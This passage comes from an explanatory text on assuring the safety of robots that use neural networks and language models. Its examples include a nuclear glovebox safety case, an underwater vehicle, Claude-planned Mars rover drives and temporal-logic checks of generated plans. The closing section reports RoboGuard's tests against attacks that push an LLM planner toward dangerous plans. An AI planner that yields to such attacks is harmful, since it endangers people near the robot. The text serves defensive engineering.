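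The patrol robot's person detector might be required to miss fewer than one person in 1,000 within three metres. The data would have to include crouching and partly hidden people in the store's own lighting. The engineers would need about 3,000 separate encounters without a miss, by the usual rule for failure-free tests. Three thousand consecutive video frames of one person would count as little more than one encounter. Suitable images of defective welds were similarly scarce in ONR's sandbox.

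This approach uses statistics and expert judgement about the data where there is no formula. It can support a modest claim about a well-defined place, but it has the same limits as other testing.

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system. Its eight stages address the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a safe operating concept, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the intended context, and verification. Engineers use AMLAS within SACE when a requirement applies to a learned component.

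### A safety case for a robotic glovebox

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) applied SACE to a glovebox, a sealed container in which people handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Two robot arms would identify, cut, clean and package samples inside it, and a network would locate objects using cameras on the box and on an arm. The arms and the box are real, but the AI that would direct the arms was hypothetical. The team included two members of York's programme, so the study is an informed but not independent trial of SACE.

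The operating limits made the task easier than most. The box controls its own lighting, pressure and humidity, the samples have low radioactivity, and the team assumed a high degree of control over the objects' size and shape. A full analysis would have taken too long, so the team limited it to four activities: moving an arm to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. They excluded passing items out of the box, which they judged infeasible with current technology.

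To find hazards, the team listed each decision the system would make and compared the true situation with the one recorded in its software. A simplified version for grasping a radioactive object looks like this:

| Tool actually on the arm | Tool according to the software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Gripper | The arm grasps the object |
| Gripper | Cutter | The arm changes tools needlessly |
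| Cutter | Gripper | The arm may damage the object and spread contamination |
| Cutter | Cutter | The arm changes tools first |

The third row matches a hazard in the study, which led the team to require that the arm have the correct tool attached when it grasps an object. In another, an arm carrying an object keeps moving towards its own mounting frame and may break the seal of the box, so the team required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame. The possible harms to people were cuts, indirect exposure to radiation and, if the whole system failed, direct exposure.

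Mulvana and colleagues suggest that the second requirement could become a requirement on the vision system, which AMLAS would then cover. However, because the frame does not move, a conventional program could use the arm's joint angles to keep the arm away from it, with an allowance for the longest object the arm may carry. Engineers could verify that program without proving anything about the network. The rule about tools might not need vision either if each tool carried an electronic tag.

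The safety case was about 40% complete when the team published it. The evidence consisted of analyses, records of changes and reviews, and did not yet include tests of a trained network against safety requirements. Engineers following SACE are meant to validate the output of each stage, but SACE does not explain how. The team relied on peer review to judge whether they had considered enough situations. They estimate that a safety case for the AI roughly doubles the time spent on safety assurance. They also found that existing guidance on nuclear safety cases focuses on sites and facilities, which makes it awkward to apply to one small system.

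### Keeping AI out of safety functions

The most cautious position is to use AI only where no safety function depends on it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for example, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Adelard thinks AI is unlikely to be an option in some highly critical applications.

The glovebox study offers some support for this view. Mulvana and colleagues found many decisions that fixed, automated behaviour could easily replace, and concluded that adding AI can make an otherwise sound system less safe. Their conclusion carries extra weight because they were trying to make the case for an AI system.

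Separating a learned component from safety functions takes some care. A network that only reports which drums are corroding has no connection to the brakes, but staff act on its reports, so the safety case must cover how they use them. Excluding learned components can also create risk. If only a network can direct an arm to cut irregular samples, the alternative may be a person cutting them by hand in a glovebox.

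Excluding the network has little disadvantage for the patrol robot, because a lidar and a conventional program can prevent most collisions. Where no conventional sensor detects the hazard, as with the clear puddle, the operator has to change the surroundings, accept slower work or assure the network by York's methods. One robot may well need all of these approaches for different hazards.

### An underwater vehicle

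A study under the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, combined proofs about neural networks with a wider argument. The study's vehicle, described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, is a low-cost BlueROV that follows a pipe or cable along the seabed while avoiding obstacles. GPS does not work under water, currents push the vehicle about, and it has to find the pipe by sonar. A neural network labels each part of the sonar image, for instance as pipe or seabed.

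The researchers verified properties of the sonar networks and some aspects of the *closed loop*, in which the network's output steers the vehicle and so changes the next sonar image. A simple calculation shows what a closed-loop proof can add. Let e be the vehicle's distance from the pipe. Suppose that at each step the controller removes half the distance it measures, the measurement is wrong by up to 0.2 m and the current pushes the vehicle by up to 0.1 m. Then:

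new e ≤ 0.5e + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5e + 0.2

If e starts at 0.4 m or less, it stays within that limit. If the sonar can detect the pipe up to a metre away, the vehicle will not lose it, even though every measurement may be wrong. But a current of 0.5 m per step would raise the limit to 1.2 m, and the vehicle could lose the pipe. The researchers therefore also used *online reachability*, which recalculates where the vehicle could go during the mission, using up-to-date information about its surroundings.

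The proof in this example assumes that the network's error stays below 0.2 m. Verifying local robustness can show that slight noise in a particular image changes the error little, but not that the error is small for an image of a pipe half buried in sand, so trials have to support the 0.2 m assumption.

The study used GSN to break the mission down into claims, and bowtie diagrams to organise the hazards. A bowtie diagram puts a dangerous event in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on one side, and its consequences on the other. Losing the pipe could be one such event, and the closed-loop proof could be evidence for a barrier. Other parts of the work covered faults, the battery and runtime monitoring.

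### Planning a drive on Mars with a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to continue text, though some also accept pictures. Current verifiers are far from able to prove a useful property for every instruction such a model might receive. However, the model can output a plan that people and programs check before any robot moves.

Human planners normally study the terrain for NASA's Perseverance rover and choose waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models did this work for two drives in December 2025. The models used inputs including orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars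 Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, critiqued and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which NASA developed for an earlier mission.

Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. That figure reflects the simulation's detail, not the number of trials. The engineers also reviewed the route. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not received showed the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route more finely there. Anthropic calls the changes minor, but they mean that NASA's phrase "without the input of human route planners" applies to the first draft and not to the route the rover received.

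Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Its own navigation system, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints. Two successful drives cannot establish a failure rate, and they tested Claude only in combination with simulation, human review and AutoNav. The engineers expect the method to halve planning time. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports this estimate without supporting measurements.

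### Checking generated plans

Temporal logic can automate part of such a review. Suppose a language model plans a patrol from the instruction "photograph row 2 and come back", and the robot must stay out of row 3 and end at its charger:

(□ ¬row_3) ∧ ◇ charger

The symbol ∧ means "and". If the model proposes ⟨row 1, row 3, row 2, charger⟩, a checker rejects the plan at its second step and can have the model generate another. The check takes a fraction of a second because it covers one finite list, whereas verifying the model would require checking every list it could produce.

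Adelard argues that an AI planner with a high failure rate may still be acceptable if a conventional system can reliably judge each plan. Suppose one plan in five is unsafe, and the checker passes every safe plan and one unsafe plan in 100. Of the plans that pass, the unsafe share is:

0.2 × 0.01 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0025

That is one plan in 400. This result depends far more on the checker than on the planner, so most of the assurance work should go into the checker.

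Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a system of this kind, RoboGuard, in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. A trusted language model, kept separate from the planner, turns general safety rules into temporal logic for the robot's current surroundings. A conventional algorithm then changes any plan that breaks these rules. Under attacks designed to make the planner produce dangerous plans, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

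This is a large improvement under harsh conditions, but 2.5% is still one plan in 40. Even if the logical step is exact, the outcome can be unsafe, because a language model writes the formulas and may leave out a rule. Where the rules are few and fixed, as in the waste store, engineers can avoid that risk by writing the formulas themselves. The checker also relies on the robot's map. If a worker has moved a radioactive drum from row 3 to row 2 since the last survey, the plan ⟨row 1, row 2, charger⟩ passes the check and takes the robot straight to the drum.
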